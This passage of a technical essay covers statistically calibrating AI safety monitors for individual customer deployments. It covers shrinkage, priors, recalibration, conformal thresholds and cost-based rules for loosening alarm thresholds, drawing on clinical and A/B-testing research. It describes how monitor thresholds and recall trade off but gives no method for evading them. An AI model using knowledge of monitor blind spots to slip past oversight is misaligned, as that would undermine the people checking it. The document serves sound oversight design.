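Medicare's fix made the target depend on a covariate, a known characteristic such as size or industry. The provider then needs exchangeability only among customers with the same characteristics. *Externally Controlled Trials* (Zhu, Izem and colleagues, 2026), a review of clinical trials that borrow patients from outside sources, distinguishes the differences that such an adjustment can remove from those it can't. Analysts can correct for a measured difference between patients from two sources, such as tumour size. If patients from the two sources have the same measured characteristics but still have different outcomes, the correction leaves a bias.

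The right covariate depends on the rate being estimated. In *Do small hospitals have lower quality?*, a study of the English health service, heart-attack death rates were 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points lower in hospitals with more than 550 beds than in those with fewer than 400. This is a large difference given the average of 5.3%. But hospital size had no significant association with deaths from hip fracture or stroke. Similarly, a customer's size might predict its share of harmful sessions but not its false-positive rate.

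A covariate can also affect how much deployments vary. George and colleagues found that small hospitals differed more from one another than large ones did. In their model, the between-hospital variance was about 40% lower for hospitals with 467 heart-attack patients over three years than for those with almost none. If small customers also vary more, using a single between-deployment variance for all customers gives the small ones' own data too little weight.

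Medicare could learn these patterns from thousands of hospitals. A provider with 40 deployments across five industries and two sizes has an average of four deployments for each combination. Estimating the effects of industry and size separately and adding them takes less data than estimating each combination on its own, but it assumes that size has the same effect in every industry.

Clustering puts similar deployments into groups and shrinks each deployment's estimate towards its group's average. Splitting 40 deployments into five clusters leaves about eight in each, too few to estimate the variance within a cluster reliably.

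Li's method gives each unit its own neighbourhood instead of using fixed boundaries. The units are A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a web page to random groups of users and compares the results. For each test, the method finds the 30 others with the most similar amount and timing of traffic. From these it picks between 6 and 20 with similar predicted results, and shrinks the test's result towards their average.

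Li evaluated this on simulations based on 78 tests from the online retailer ASOS. Shrinking every result towards one overall average reduced the mean squared error by only 1.2%, while shrinking towards neighbours reduced it by up to 27.2%. The estimate improved in 82.4% of tests. The evidence comes from a single company, and the true effects were approximated from longer periods of data.

Li chooses a unit's neighbours using a prediction of its result from other data, because using the result itself would count its noise twice. Suppose a provider instead chose deployments with alarm rates near 3% because the new customer had nine alarms in 300 sessions. The pooled estimate would be about 3%, and so would the combined estimate, even if the nine alarms were mostly bad luck.

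### Priors that borrow less from a poor match

When the provider doesn't know in advance which customers are unusual, it can use a heavy-tailed prior, which shrinks extreme results less than a bell-curve prior does. Under a bell-curve prior, the estimate moves toward the average by a fixed share of its distance from it, however large that distance is. A heavy-tailed prior gives extreme rates more probability, so the estimate for a deployment far from the average stays close to its observed rate.

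Tweedie's formula, which Polson and colleagues analyse, shows why. If sampling noise follows a bell curve with variance V, and m(x) is how common an observed rate of x is across deployments, then

combined estimate = x + V × (slope of log m(x)).

If m is a bell curve, its logarithm gets steeper further from the average, so the correction keeps growing. If the true rates instead follow a Cauchy distribution, a heavy-tailed curve, the slope flattens again far from the average, and the correction shrinks to about 2V divided by the distance. With a pooled rate of 1% and a V of 0.33, an observed rate of 6% becomes about 4.0% with the bell-curve prior and 5.9% with the Cauchy prior.

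Polson and colleagues recommend the horseshoe prior, which pulls ordinary units strongly towards the centre but barely moves extreme ones. They warn against estimating the slope by smoothing the observed rates directly, because the result may not correspond to any possible prior. Heavy tails are also hard to learn from 40 deployments, which may include only one or two extreme cases. A monitoring fault can also look like an extreme case. If a logging error hides most of a customer's alarms, a heavy-tailed prior will pull the false low rate less towards the centre than a lighter-tailed prior would.

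Statisticians use several priors in clinical trials that borrow less from outside data when those data conflict with the trial's own. The simplest, the power prior, counts each outside patient as a fraction of a patient. For the new customer, the pooled evidence would count as fewer than the current 200 sessions.

| Fraction of the pooled evidence used | Prior sample size | Estimate from 9 alarms in 300 |
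|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 2.5% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 2.9% |
| 0 | 0 | 3.0% |

The fraction is hard to choose. Zhu and colleagues report that giving it its own prior and estimating it from the data works poorly, because the data contain very little information about it. The elastic prior instead widens as the measured conflict between the two sources grows. With enough observations it borrows fully from matching sources and not at all from conflicting ones, but a new customer rarely has that many.

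A mixture prior combines the pooled prior with a vague one and shifts weight toward whichever predicted the local data better. Suppose the provider starts with 90% on Beta(2, 198) and 10% on a prior that treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. With nine alarms in 300, the pooled prior's weight rises to 98%, because the vague prior spreads its probability so widely that it predicts nine alarms even worse. The estimate remains 2.2%. With 30 alarms in 300, the vague prior gets nearly all the weight, and the estimate is about 10.3% instead of the 6.4% the pooled prior alone would give.

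None of these priors would have helped the 20 small customers or the small hospitals. They take effect when one unit's data look extreme, and one harmful session in 200 does not look extreme. The provider would still need the group-level check to find the problem.

### Limiting the harm to an unusual deployment

Shrinkage can make the estimate for an unusual deployment worse while reducing the total error, as happened with some of the census villages. If it cuts the squared error by 0.1 for each of 39 deployments and raises it by 2 for one other, the total still falls by 1.9. George and colleagues therefore warn against the common belief that shrinkage can do no harm.

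In the early 1970s, the statisticians Bradley Efron and Carl Morris proposed a way to limit this harm, the limited translation rule. The analyst calculates the usual combined estimate but never lets it move more than a set distance from the direct estimate. If that distance is c standard errors, and sampling noise follows a bell curve, the average squared error for any deployment is at most

V(1 + c²).

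The direct estimate has an average squared error of V. Moving it by at most c√V can add no more than c²V to that error, because the movement is always towards the pool and so tends to cancel noise. The next table applies the rule to the 40-deployment example, where every deployment has a standard error of 0.57 points.

| Largest permitted move | New customer's estimate | Typical error across all deployments | Highest typical error for any deployment |
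|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct estimate) | 3.0% | 0.57 points | 0.57 points |
| Half a standard error | 2.7% | 0.48 points | 0.64 points |
| One standard error | 2.4% | 0.45 points | 0.81 points |
| No limit | 2.2% | 0.44 points | no limit |

The rule limits how far the estimate can move from the customer's own figure, not how far a threshold can move from the global default. A limit of one standard error makes the estimates almost no worse on average, and the provider doesn't need to know in advance which deployments are unusual.

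Because the limit is measured in standard errors, it does little to protect customers with small samples. With no alarms in 50 sessions, the standard error is 1.4 points, so the usual move from 0% to 0.8% is well within the limit. For the 20 small customers, a limit of one standard error would raise each estimate from 0.14% to 0.28%, still only a little over half the group's rate of 0.5%.

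## Deciding which part of the calibration becomes local

The combined estimate of 2.2% suggests that the new customer has too many false alarms, but it doesn't show what the provider should change. The provider could keep the default, move all the customer's scores up or down, stretch or compress them as well, set a separate threshold, or retrain the monitor. Larger changes can correct more kinds of error but usually need more local data.

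### From an offset to a new monitor

Statisticians usually adjust a score on the scale of log-odds. A score p between 0 and 1 has log-odds of z = log(p / (1 − p)), and the adjusted log-odds z′ are

offset only: z′ = a + z

offset and slope: z′ = a + bz.

The offset a raises or lowers every score. The slope b spreads the scores out if it is above 1 and pulls them together if it is below 1.

| Choice | Quantities estimated locally | Error it can correct |
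|---|---|---|
| Keep the default | 0 | None |
| Offset | 1 | All scores are too high or too low |
| Offset and slope | 2 | Scores are also too extreme or too cautious |
| Local threshold | 1 | Too many or too few alarms |
| Refit the monitor | 1 per coefficient, plus an offset | Harmful cases don't rank above benign ones |

If a monitor has a single threshold t, adjusting its scores with an offset or slope has the same effect as changing the threshold. When b is positive, the adjusted score a + bz exceeds t exactly when the original score z exceeds (t − a)/b. These adjustments keep the scores in the same order, so only refitting can improve a monitor that ranks local cases badly. A separate slope is useful when the provider reads scores as probabilities or uses two thresholds.

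An offset can be estimated from every session, while a local threshold depends on the few with the highest scores. Suppose benign scores follow the earlier bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1, and the customer's scores differ from the pool's only by a shift. With 300 benign sessions, the average score has a standard error of 0.06, while the cutoff for the top 1% has a standard error of 0.22. Estimating the threshold directly would take about 14 times as many sessions to match the precision of the average.

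That saving depends on the scores having the same spread everywhere. If the customer's benign scores had the pool's average but a standard deviation of 1.3, the offset would be zero and the default threshold would give 3.7% false alarms instead of 1%. Harmful scores also may not shift with the benign ones. If only the benign scores rose by 1, compensating by raising a threshold set for 5% false alarms by 1 would cut recall from 76% to 38%.

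Hospitals usually estimate the offset from patients with and without the outcome, choosing the value that makes the average predicted risk equal the observed share of cases. This method fails on the new customer's 300 sessions because none of them is harmful. The best-fitting offset is then minus infinity, which makes every score 0, so the monitor would never flag a session.

### What hospitals found

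Hospitals often use risk models developed elsewhere, and sometimes adding an offset is enough to correct them. In *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017) examined a model that predicts whether a prostate cancer is slow-growing. In the original data, 20% of the 409 patients had such a cancer, compared with 49% of 278 men in Rotterdam whose cancers were found through screening. The best offset was 2.58, so a man with an original prediction of 5% would get 41%. The best slope was 1.01, so the original scores already had the right spread.

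Refitting all seven coefficients to the Rotterdam data made the predictions too extreme for new patients. Vergouwe and colleagues estimated that the refitted model would have a slope of 0.86 in new data, where 1 is ideal. When they refitted it to only the first 100 men, the estimated slope was 0.76.

A local threshold helped when hospitals wanted to catch a fixed share of cases. In *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022) trained COVID-19 screening models at four English hospital groups and tested each at the other three, aiming for a recall of 85%.

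| Test site | Local positive cases used to set the threshold | Recall, original threshold | Recall, local threshold | Recall, retrained locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 145 | 75.7% | 80.4% | 81.4% |
| Portsmouth | 439 | 67.2% | 79.2% | 80.1% |
| Birmingham | 93 | 71.0% | 88.3% | 86.1% |
| Bedfordshire | 30 | 86.2% | 86.2% | 86.2% |

Changing the threshold achieved most of the gain in recall. Retraining improved the average AUROC at each site by 0.02 or less. But the hospitals could aim for a recall target because they had confirmed positive cases, which a monitor's provider usually lacks.

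Some models do need retraining. *Prediction across healthcare settings* tested models that predict which emergency patients a hospital will admit. Models from another hospital had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.85, compared with 0.87 to 0.94 for models trained on site, a gap that changing the offset or threshold could not have closed.

Adjusting scores without checking the threshold can also unintentionally change the number of alarms. In *External validation of a paediatric Smart triage model*, recalibration at one hospital lowered the predicted risks. To keep about the same number of children in each triage category, the researchers had to lower one threshold from 0.08 to 0.026 and the other from 0.4 to 0.13. *Deep learning–assisted malaria microscopy with sensitivity-aware threshold optimization* recommends freezing the model, then recalibrating the scores, then choosing the threshold, and finally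 testing once on patients whose data were not used in the earlier steps. A monitor's provider could follow the same order and store the score scale and threshold as a single setting, so that nobody changes one without the other.

### Closed testing

Vergouwe and colleagues proposed a rule for choosing between these updates, called closed testing. It allows a larger change only if the data show that a smaller one fits significantly worse. For a model with p coefficients besides its offset, the analyst fits all the versions to the local data and makes up to three comparisons:

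1. Compare the refitted model with the original, which has p + 1 fewer fitted quantities. If the refitted model isn't significantly better, keep the original.
2. Otherwise, compare it with the offset-only version, which has p fewer. If it isn't significantly better, use the offset.
3. Otherwise, compare it with the version that has an offset and slope, which has p − 1 fewer. If it isn't significantly better, use the offset and slope. If it is, refit.

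Each comparison uses a likelihood ratio test, which measures how much more probable the refitted model makes the observed outcomes, allowing for its extra parameters. For the prostate model, refitting was significantly better than keeping the original (p < 0.001) but not significantly better than adding an offset (p = 0.40), so the procedure chose the offset. In simulations where the original model was correct, tests at the 5% level wrongly changed it in 5% to 8% of samples.

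A small sample often can't show that the original is wrong, so keeping it under this rule is not evidence that it fits. A large sample can make a trivial gain statistically significant. In *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues (2017) applied a model of early-pregnancy outcomes to 873 patients at another hospital. The model's Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes (lower is better), fell from 0.286 to 0.278 with offsets, 0.267 with offsets and slopes, and 0.266 with refitting. Closed testing chose refitting, although it improved the score by only 0.001 over offsets and slopes.

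The choice can also depend on which patients happen to be in the sample. Al-Farra, de Mol and colleagues (2021), in *Update and, internal and temporal-validation of the FRANCE-2 and ACC-TAVI*, applied closed testing to two models using data from 6,177 Dutch heart-valve patients, of whom 280 had died. For one model, closed testing selected an offset. When they repeated it on 1,000 samples drawn with replacement from the same patients, it selected refitting in 628 and an offset in 339. These counts probably overstate the instability, because duplicated patients make small differences look better supported. Still, a provider that uses closed testing should repeat it on resampled data and require a minimum improvement as well as statistical significance.

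Closed testing doesn't work on benign sessions alone. If the default scores are high enough for the first test to reject them, the second test will select an offset of minus infinity, because a monitor that never predicts harm fits harmless data perfectly.

### Recalibration against refitting

Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) made the most direct comparison of these strategies over time in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*. They started with a model that predicted whether US lung-transplant patients would die within a year, updated it every quarter from 2010 to 2015, and tested each version on the next quarter's patients. The test period included 10,948 patients.

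| Strategy | Quantities re-estimated | Brier score, one quarter of data | AUROC, one quarter | Brier score, eight quarters of data | AUROC, eight quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.118 | 0.603 |
| Offset | 1 | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.113 | 0.608 |
| Offset and slope | 2 | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.113 | 0.607 |
| Closed testing | Varies | 0.116 | 0.575 | 0.114 | 0.600 |
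| Refit | 15 | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.113 | 0.602 |

With one quarter's data, refitting was no better than leaving the model alone, while a single offset gave the best results. Refitting needed eight quarters to reach the same Brier score. An average quarter had 456 patients but only 60 deaths, or four for each quantity in the refitted model. Van Calster and colleagues cite guidelines that the rarer outcome group should have at least 10 cases per coefficient, and preferably 20. A monitor with 15 coefficients would therefore need 150 to 300 harmful sessions, and the Beam probe has about 350,000 parameters.

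The transplant data favoured the offset to some extent, because deaths within a year fell from 17.8% of patients in the original data to 13.2% in the test period, and an offset corrects that kind of change. The study also followed one national registry over time rather than moving a model to new hospitals. Schnellinger and colleagues warn that an offset may not be enough where patients' characteristics change more.

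### Separate thresholds for each group

Conformal prediction is a family of methods for setting thresholds with a guaranteed error rate, whatever the distribution of the scores. To limit false alarms to a rate α using n benign cases, the analyst sorts their scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Mondrian conformal prediction does this separately for each group, so its guarantee holds within each group, on average over possible calibration samples.

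Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, tested this on 4,591 Americans' views of how AI will affect the country. For each person, a model produced a set of likely answers from a five-point scale, and the threshold determined which answers to include. The target was 90% coverage, meaning the set should contain the real answer for 90% of people. The researchers divided people into 12 groups by race and education, which averaged between 32 and 355 calibration cases each.

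They also tried pulling each group's threshold towards the global one:

combined threshold = w × group threshold + (1 − w) × global threshold, with w = n / (n + 50).

The weight w was 0.39 for the smallest group and 0.88 for the largest. The table shows the results for the most accurate model over 100 random splits of the data.

| | Global threshold | Group thresholds | Combined thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
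| Gap between best- and worst-covered groups, average over divisions | 13.5 points | 14.7 points | 13.3 points |
| Lowest and highest group coverage, each averaged over divisions | 86.7%, 92.3% | 89.7%, 93.5% | 89.5%, 92.9% |
| Average number of answers in the set | 3.240 | 3.275 | 3.251 |

Rafe and Das conclude that group thresholds don't reliably make coverage more equal. The second row shows a benefit they don't emphasise. When averaged over the 100 divisions, coverage differed less between groups, with a range of 3.8 points instead of 5.6. Within a single division, however, the thresholds for small groups were so noisy that the gap grew on average. A provider calibrates the monitor only once for each customer, so its thresholds are subject to the noise of a single sample.

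The combined thresholds did about as well as the global one on the first row and better on the second. With the three other models, combining narrowed the average gap for two and widened it for one. The smallest groups had only about 30 test cases, which makes one standard error more than five points, so much of each gap is noise in the test. Combining also loses the formal guarantee, which depends on the threshold's position among the sorted scores.

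### Why the weight is unsafe for a 1% threshold

These results are for an error rate of 10%. With 32 cases, the group threshold is the 30th lowest score, or the third highest. For a 1% rate, it would be the 33rd lowest of 32 scores, which doesn't exist, so the threshold is infinite. A finite threshold at that rate requires at least 99 cases, and eight of the 12 groups have fewer. A weighted average that gives an infinite group threshold a weight of 0.39 is also infinite.

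A programmer might replace the infinite value with the highest score in the sample, but one unusual session could then set the local threshold. In the bell-curve example, the global threshold for 1% false alarms is 2.33 and catches 51% of harm. If one of a customer's 32 benign sessions is an authorised security exercise that scores 6, the combined threshold is 0.39 × 6 + 0.61 × 2.33 = 3.76, which catches only 8%.

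The constant of 50 is also too small for a 1% rate. Rafe and Das chose it to match the size of their smallest groups. When the global sample is large, their derivation implies that the best constant is

σ² / b²,

where σ²/n is the sampling variance of the group threshold and b is the distance between the group's true threshold and the global one. Under a bell curve, σ² is 2.9 for a 10% threshold and 13.9 for a 1% threshold. If 50 were right at 10%, the same distance between groups would call for about 240 at 1%, and the weight for 32 cases would fall from 0.39 to 0.12. Even that figure is unreliable, because the variance formula needs several cases beyond the threshold and a sample of 32 contains, on average, a third of one.

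Marani, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues note in *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) that calibrating each class separately is often too conservative for rare classes with little data. In their field, a conservative threshold includes nearly every possible answer, but on a safety monitor it would let nearly every session pass.

### Shrinking the alarm rate instead

The provider can avoid averaging thresholds by estimating the false-positive rate at several thresholds fixed in advance. At each one, it counts the customer's false alarms and combines that count with the pooled rate, using the beta-binomial method described earlier. It then picks the lowest threshold whose combined rate meets the target.

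The next table does this for the new customer's 300 sessions, using invented counts of sessions above the default threshold. The pooled evidence has the weight of 200 sessions throughout.

| Pooled rate at the threshold | Customer's alarms out of 300 | Direct estimate | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% (default) | 9 | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| 0.7% | 7 | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 1.7% | 1.2% |
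| 0.4% | 4 | 1.3% | 0.96% |
| 0.3% | 3 | 1.0% | 0.72% |

For a target of 1%, the direct estimates lead to the threshold in the last row. The combined estimates lead to the threshold one row earlier, which is lower and catches at least as much harm.

An extreme score does less damage with this method because each session counts as at most one alarm. In the example with 32 sessions, the security exercise counts the same whether it scores 3 or 6. The combined rate reaches 1% at the threshold where the pooled rate is 0.66%, since (200 × 0.66% + 1) / 232 is 1%. That threshold is 2.48 instead of 3.76, and it catches 45% of harm instead of 8%.

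The result also doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, because an alarm count is the same whether the scores are probabilities or log-odds. An average of thresholds does depend on the scale. Averaging 0.9 and 0.999 equally gives about 0.95 if the provider averages probabilities and about 0.99 if it averages log-odds.

The method still needs an estimate of how much deployments differ at each threshold, which is hard to get where alarms are rare. The chosen threshold is also only a best estimate, so the customer's true rate may well be above 1%.

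### Borrowing from other groups with a guarantee

Hierarchical conformal prediction combines evidence from many groups without assuming a particular distribution of scores. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) describes the original method, which Lee and colleagues developed for groups with no data of their own. The method gives each of K calibration groups a weight of 1/(K + 1), divided equally among the group's cases. It assigns the new group's weight, also 1/(K + 1), to an infinite score because that group's real scores are unknown. The threshold is the lowest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 1 − α.

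The threshold is therefore finite only if 1/(K + 1) is no larger than α. A false-positive rate of 10% requires nine calibration groups, and a rate of 1% requires 99. A provider with 40 deployments would get an infinite threshold at 1%, no matter how many sessions it had reviewed in each.

The method of Mallick and colleagues uses a few cases from the new group to reduce the infinite part. It works in four steps:

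1. Keep the other groups that have more cases than the new one.
2. Pick one of them at random as a "donor" and remove it from the calibration data. The new group is then treated as if it had the donor's size.
3. Use half of the new group's cases to adjust its predictions towards its own average, and make the same kind of adjustment in the calibration groups.
4. Calibrate with the remaining cases, and give an infinite score only to the new group's missing ones.

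The researchers tested this on the incomes of recent immigrants in 212 areas of California. In each of 1,000 trials, they used 20 areas to help predict one person's income in another area, with a target coverage of 90%.

| Cases from the new area | Coverage | Average width of the predicted income range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.3% | $523,195 |
| 5 | 97.0% | $315,773 |
| 10 | 96.3% | $247,714 |
| 20 | 93.8% | $174,906 |

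Conformal prediction using only the new area's cases gave infinite ranges with fewer than 20 cases, and ranges averaging $211,223 wide with 20. Much of the improvement probably came from step 3, which works like a partial offset. In a simulation with 20 local cases, the average width was 13.6 with this step and 26.7 without it.

These gains don't carry over easily to a 1% false-positive rate. Suppose the provider has reviewed 500 benign sessions at each of 40 deployments and 300 at the new customer, and skips step 3 because the monitor's scores are fixed. The customer has a weight of 1/40, and 200 of its notional 500 sessions are missing, so the infinite part is 1/40 × 200/500, or exactly 1%. The threshold is finite but equals the highest benign score in the pool of nearly 20,000 sessions. In the bell-curve example, that threshold would catch about 5% of harm.

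The guarantee also requires the groups to be exchangeable and their sizes to be unrelated to their scores. Medicare's hospitals would have broken the second condition, because the small ones had higher death rates. Even when both conditions hold, the guarantee is an average over the groups that could have been the new one and the cases drawn from them. Suppose a provider had enough harmful sessions to calibrate its monitor to a 10% limit on missed harm. If the monitor missed 8% of the harmful sessions at each of 39 customers and 88% at the fortieth, the average would be 10% and the provider would meet its limit.

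## Deciding whether the local value replaces the default

Combining the new customer's own sessions with the pooled evidence gives an estimated false alarm rate of 2.2% and a probability of about 0.99 that the true rate exceeds the 1% target. Whether the provider should raise the threshold also depends on how much harm a higher threshold would miss and how much a miss matters compared with a false alarm.

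In *Monitoring Adverse Events Through Bayesian Nonparametric Clustering Across Studies*, Yuan, Roberts and colleagues (2025) first estimate the rates of side effects in clinical trials, then decide whether to act on them. They write that "estimating parameters is only half the solution to the inference problem". They use separate cutoffs for revealing which patients received the drug and for reporting to the regulator, and propose choosing these cutoffs by simulating how often each would lead to a wrong decision.

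### How many false alarms a miss is worth

Suppose the threshold that brings this customer's estimated rate down to 1% has a recall of 75% on the central test set, compared with 90% at the default. If 1 session in 1,000 is harmful, raising the threshold has two effects per 1,000 sessions:

- False alarms fall from 22 to 10, a saving of 12.
- Missed harmful sessions rise from 0.10 to 0.25, an increase of 0.15.

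Dividing 12 by 0.15 gives 80, so loosening pays only if a miss costs less than about 80 false alarms. If h is the share of sessions that are harmful, Δf the fall in the false-positive rate and Δr the fall in recall, the break-even cost ratio is

(1 − h)Δf / (hΔr).

About 1 in 81 of the alarms that loosening removes is real. At the default, about 1 in 25 of all this customer's alarms is real, but that average doesn't apply to this decision because it includes the highest-scoring alarms, which remain after the change. The provider has to decide whether catching one harmful session is worth reading 81 low-scoring alarms.

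Doctors make the same trade when they choose a risk level for treatment. Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2025) explain in *Expected Value of Sample Information Calculations for Risk Prediction Model Validation* that a doctor who treats everyone with a risk above z is judging the benefit of one correct treatment to equal the harm of (1 − z)/z unnecessary ones. With a 10% cutoff for heart medication, the benefit of one correct treatment equals the harm of nine unnecessary ones.

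Published cost ratios for AI oversight are illustrative rather than measured. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) treats letting through one of an AI agent's most dangerous actions as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. Kaur treats releasing an unsafe model as 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. For this customer, loosening the monitor gains the equivalent of 4.5 false alarms per 1,000 sessions at a ratio of 50, but loses the equivalent of 3 at a ratio of 100. Gao's similar formula for agent monitors also subtracts the cost of running the monitor, but Gao did not measure the costs either.

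How much harm a false alarm does depends on what the alarm triggers. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors that stop a robot and restart its task when they predict failure. It calculated the false-positive rate at which needless restarts cancel out the time saved by stopping doomed attempts early. Even for an otherwise perfect detector, that rate was only 2.0% to 3.3%. One real monitor, tuned to a 5% false-positive rate, took more time than never intervening. Failures in this simulation wasted only time, so many more false alarms are acceptable from a monitor that prevents serious harm. But a provider whose alarms block customers' sessions will still break even at a lower false-positive rate than one whose alarms only notify a reviewer.

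### Uncertain harm rates and uncertain recall

The break-even of 80 relies on two figures that the provider hasn't measured at this customer. The table shows how it changes with each.

| Share of sessions that are harmful | Recall falls by 5 points | By 15 points | By 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 1,200 | 400 | 200 |
| 0.1% | 240 | 80 | 40 |
| 1% | 24 | 8 | 4 |

If the provider considers all three harmful rates equally likely, it should average the expected harm rather than use the middle row. The average rate is 0.37%. With a 15-point fall in recall, the break-even is only 21, because the 1% case accounts for almost nine-tenths of the expected harm.

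If the reviewers recognised any harm they saw, the customer's 300 benign sessions reduce the probability of the 1% case from 33% to 3%, which raises the break-even to about 98. They can't narrow the range for recall.

### Why significance doesn't settle it

A provider might instead loosen the threshold whenever a customer's false-positive rate is significantly above target, but that test doesn't account for the size of the losses from false positives and missed detections.

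*Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) uses an invented cancer treatment to show how a conventional test can lead to bad decisions. Patients live one year on average with the standard treatment, and either four months or five years with the new one. The test has a 5% chance of wrongly adopting the new treatment and a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting it. Multiplying each chance by the years lost gives an expected loss of 1/30 of a year if the new treatment is worse and 4/5 of a year if it is better. Swapping the two error rates changes these losses to 2/15 and 1/5 of a year, which cuts the larger one by three-quarters. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) recommends judging treatment rules by this product of probability and loss.

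A provider that picks a significance level by convention is also choosing, without discussing it, how heavily to weight the loss from wrongly adopting a change relative to the loss from wrongly rejecting it. According to *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a one-sided 5% test is the best rule for someone who weights the first loss about 102 times as heavily as the second. For a 1% test, the ratio is about 970.

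### Changes that are meant to be neutral

Sometimes the provider wants to show that a change does no harm, for example when it replaces the monitor with a locally refitted one that should leave recall unchanged. The easy test is to approve the change unless recall is significantly worse.

Many testing platforms approve changes that shouldn't affect users, such as code migrations, if the confidence interval for the effect contains zero. *Neutral Is Not Free* (Alcain, Kang and colleagues, 2026) examines this practice at Meta, where engineers often test such changes. Under this rule, a small, noisy test passes easily because its interval is wide, while a large, precise test can fail over a trivial loss.

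They propose a limit on expected loss instead. If the estimated effect is m, with a standard error of s, the expected loss is

s × φ(m/s) − m × Φ(−m/s),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ the area to its left. This equals the probability of harm multiplied by its average size if it occurs. The next table applies both rules to invented tests of a refitted monitor.

| Estimated change in recall | Standard error | 95% interval | Contains zero? | Expected loss of recall |
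|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 points | 10 points | −25 to +15 | Yes, approve | 7.0 points |
| −5 points | 2 points | −9 to −1 | No, block | 5.0 points |
| 0 points | 10 points | −20 to +20 | Yes, approve | 4.0 points |
| 0 points | 2 points | −4 to +4 | Yes, approve | 0.8 points |

The first change passes the interval rule and the second fails, even though the first has the higher expected loss. If the limit were 3 points, only the last change would pass, and the team proposing the third would have to collect more data.

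Alcain and colleagues tested their method on 17 past experiments, of which an expert committee had approved 14 and blocked three. The method blocked changes with an expected loss above 1% of the metric and sent those above 0.3% for review. The 1% limit reproduced all 17 of the committee's decisions, but the researchers had chosen it to fit those decisions. When they left out each experiment in turn, the method matched the committee on all 14 approvals and two of the three blocks. A simple limit on the probability of harm did equally well, because the experiments had similar precision. The argument for using expected loss therefore rests more on the mathematics than on this test.

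Expected loss also leaves out the work of making a change that achieves nothing. In simulations in *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (Schultzberg and Frånberg, 2026), a rule that stopped a test once expected loss was small launched about half of the changes that had no effect. That rule performed best when such launches carried no penalty, but a rule that required more evidence did better once a launch carried a penalty of about 2% of a typical real effect. A local calibration needs records and regular checks, so the provider should include that upkeep in its calculation.

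Raising the threshold on the same scores will almost certainly reduce recall, so testing for "no significant loss of recall" makes even less sense here. A non-significant result mainly means that the test had too few harmful cases to detect the loss.

### An asymmetric rule

Loosening and tightening differ in what the provider can observe. Before the provider loosens the monitor by raising its threshold, the sessions that would stop triggering alarms still trigger them, so reviewers can count how many are harmful. After the change, reviewers no longer see those sessions. Tightening the monitor by lowering its threshold adds false alarms that appear only after the change, but reviewers and customers notice them quickly.

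A mistaken loosening is therefore likely to last longer than a mistaken tightening. Suppose either mistake does as much harm as 10 false alarms per 1,000 sessions. The total harm equals 20 false alarms if the provider finds the mistake after 2,000 sessions, and 1,000 if nobody notices it for 100,000 sessions.

These differences suggest the following rule, which is a proposal and not an established method:

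1. Tighten if, on the best estimates, the extra harm caught is worth the extra false alarms.
2. Loosen only if the saving in false alarms still outweighs a cautious upper bound on the added misses.
3. Limit each loosening to a fall of 5 points in central recall, and check for missed harm before the next one.

Early cancer trials take similar precautions when they increase a drug's dose. Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander (2015), in *A toxicity-dependent feasibility bound for the escalation with overdose control approach*, describe a method that gives the next patient a dose with a preset probability of exceeding the highest tolerable one. *Adaptive Estimation of Personalized Maximum Tolerated Dose* does this by using a chosen percentile of the estimated limit instead of its median. *Practical implementation of the partial ordering continual reassessment method* adds step limits for a trial of two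 drugs. The doctors may change only one thing at a time, may at most double a drug's dose, and may not increase either dose after a serious reaction in the latest group. A provider could likewise avoid changing the threshold and the monitor together, and stop loosening the threshold if it finds a missed attack.

To apply the rule to the new customer, the provider needs a range for both the share of harmful traffic and the fall in local recall. Suppose the pooled evidence gives an average harmful share of 0.1% and counts as much as 2,000 sessions, as in the earlier example of small customers. Adding the 300 benign sessions lowers the estimate to 0.087%. Suppose also that the expected fall in local recall equals the central estimate, with a 5% chance that the fall is about twice as large. The next table splits the change into two steps and gives the results per 1,000 sessions.

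| False-positive rate | Central recall | False alarms saved | Added misses, best estimate | Added misses, 95% bound | Break-even, best estimate | Break-even, 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2% to 1.6% | 90% to 85% | 6 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 138 | 48 |
| 1.6% to 1.0% | 85% to 75% | 6 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 69 | 24 |
| 2.2% to 1.0% | 90% to 75% | 12 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 92 | 32 |

If a miss is as bad as 40 false alarms, the first step passes the cautious test and the full change fails. If a miss is as bad as 50, both fail, although the best estimates favour both. The first step offers a better trade-off because it removes the least suspicious alarms, which is one reason to limit the step size. The other reason is the chance to learn between steps. Doctors in a cancer trial see their patients' reactions, but a provider sees missed harm only if reviewers keep reading sessions that no longer raise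 an alarm.

### Does the rule penalise small customers?

If reviewers had judged 3,000 of the customer's sessions benign instead of 300, with the same estimated false-positive rate, the cautious break-even for the full change would be about 70 instead of 32. A large customer could therefore get a looser threshold than an equally honest small one.

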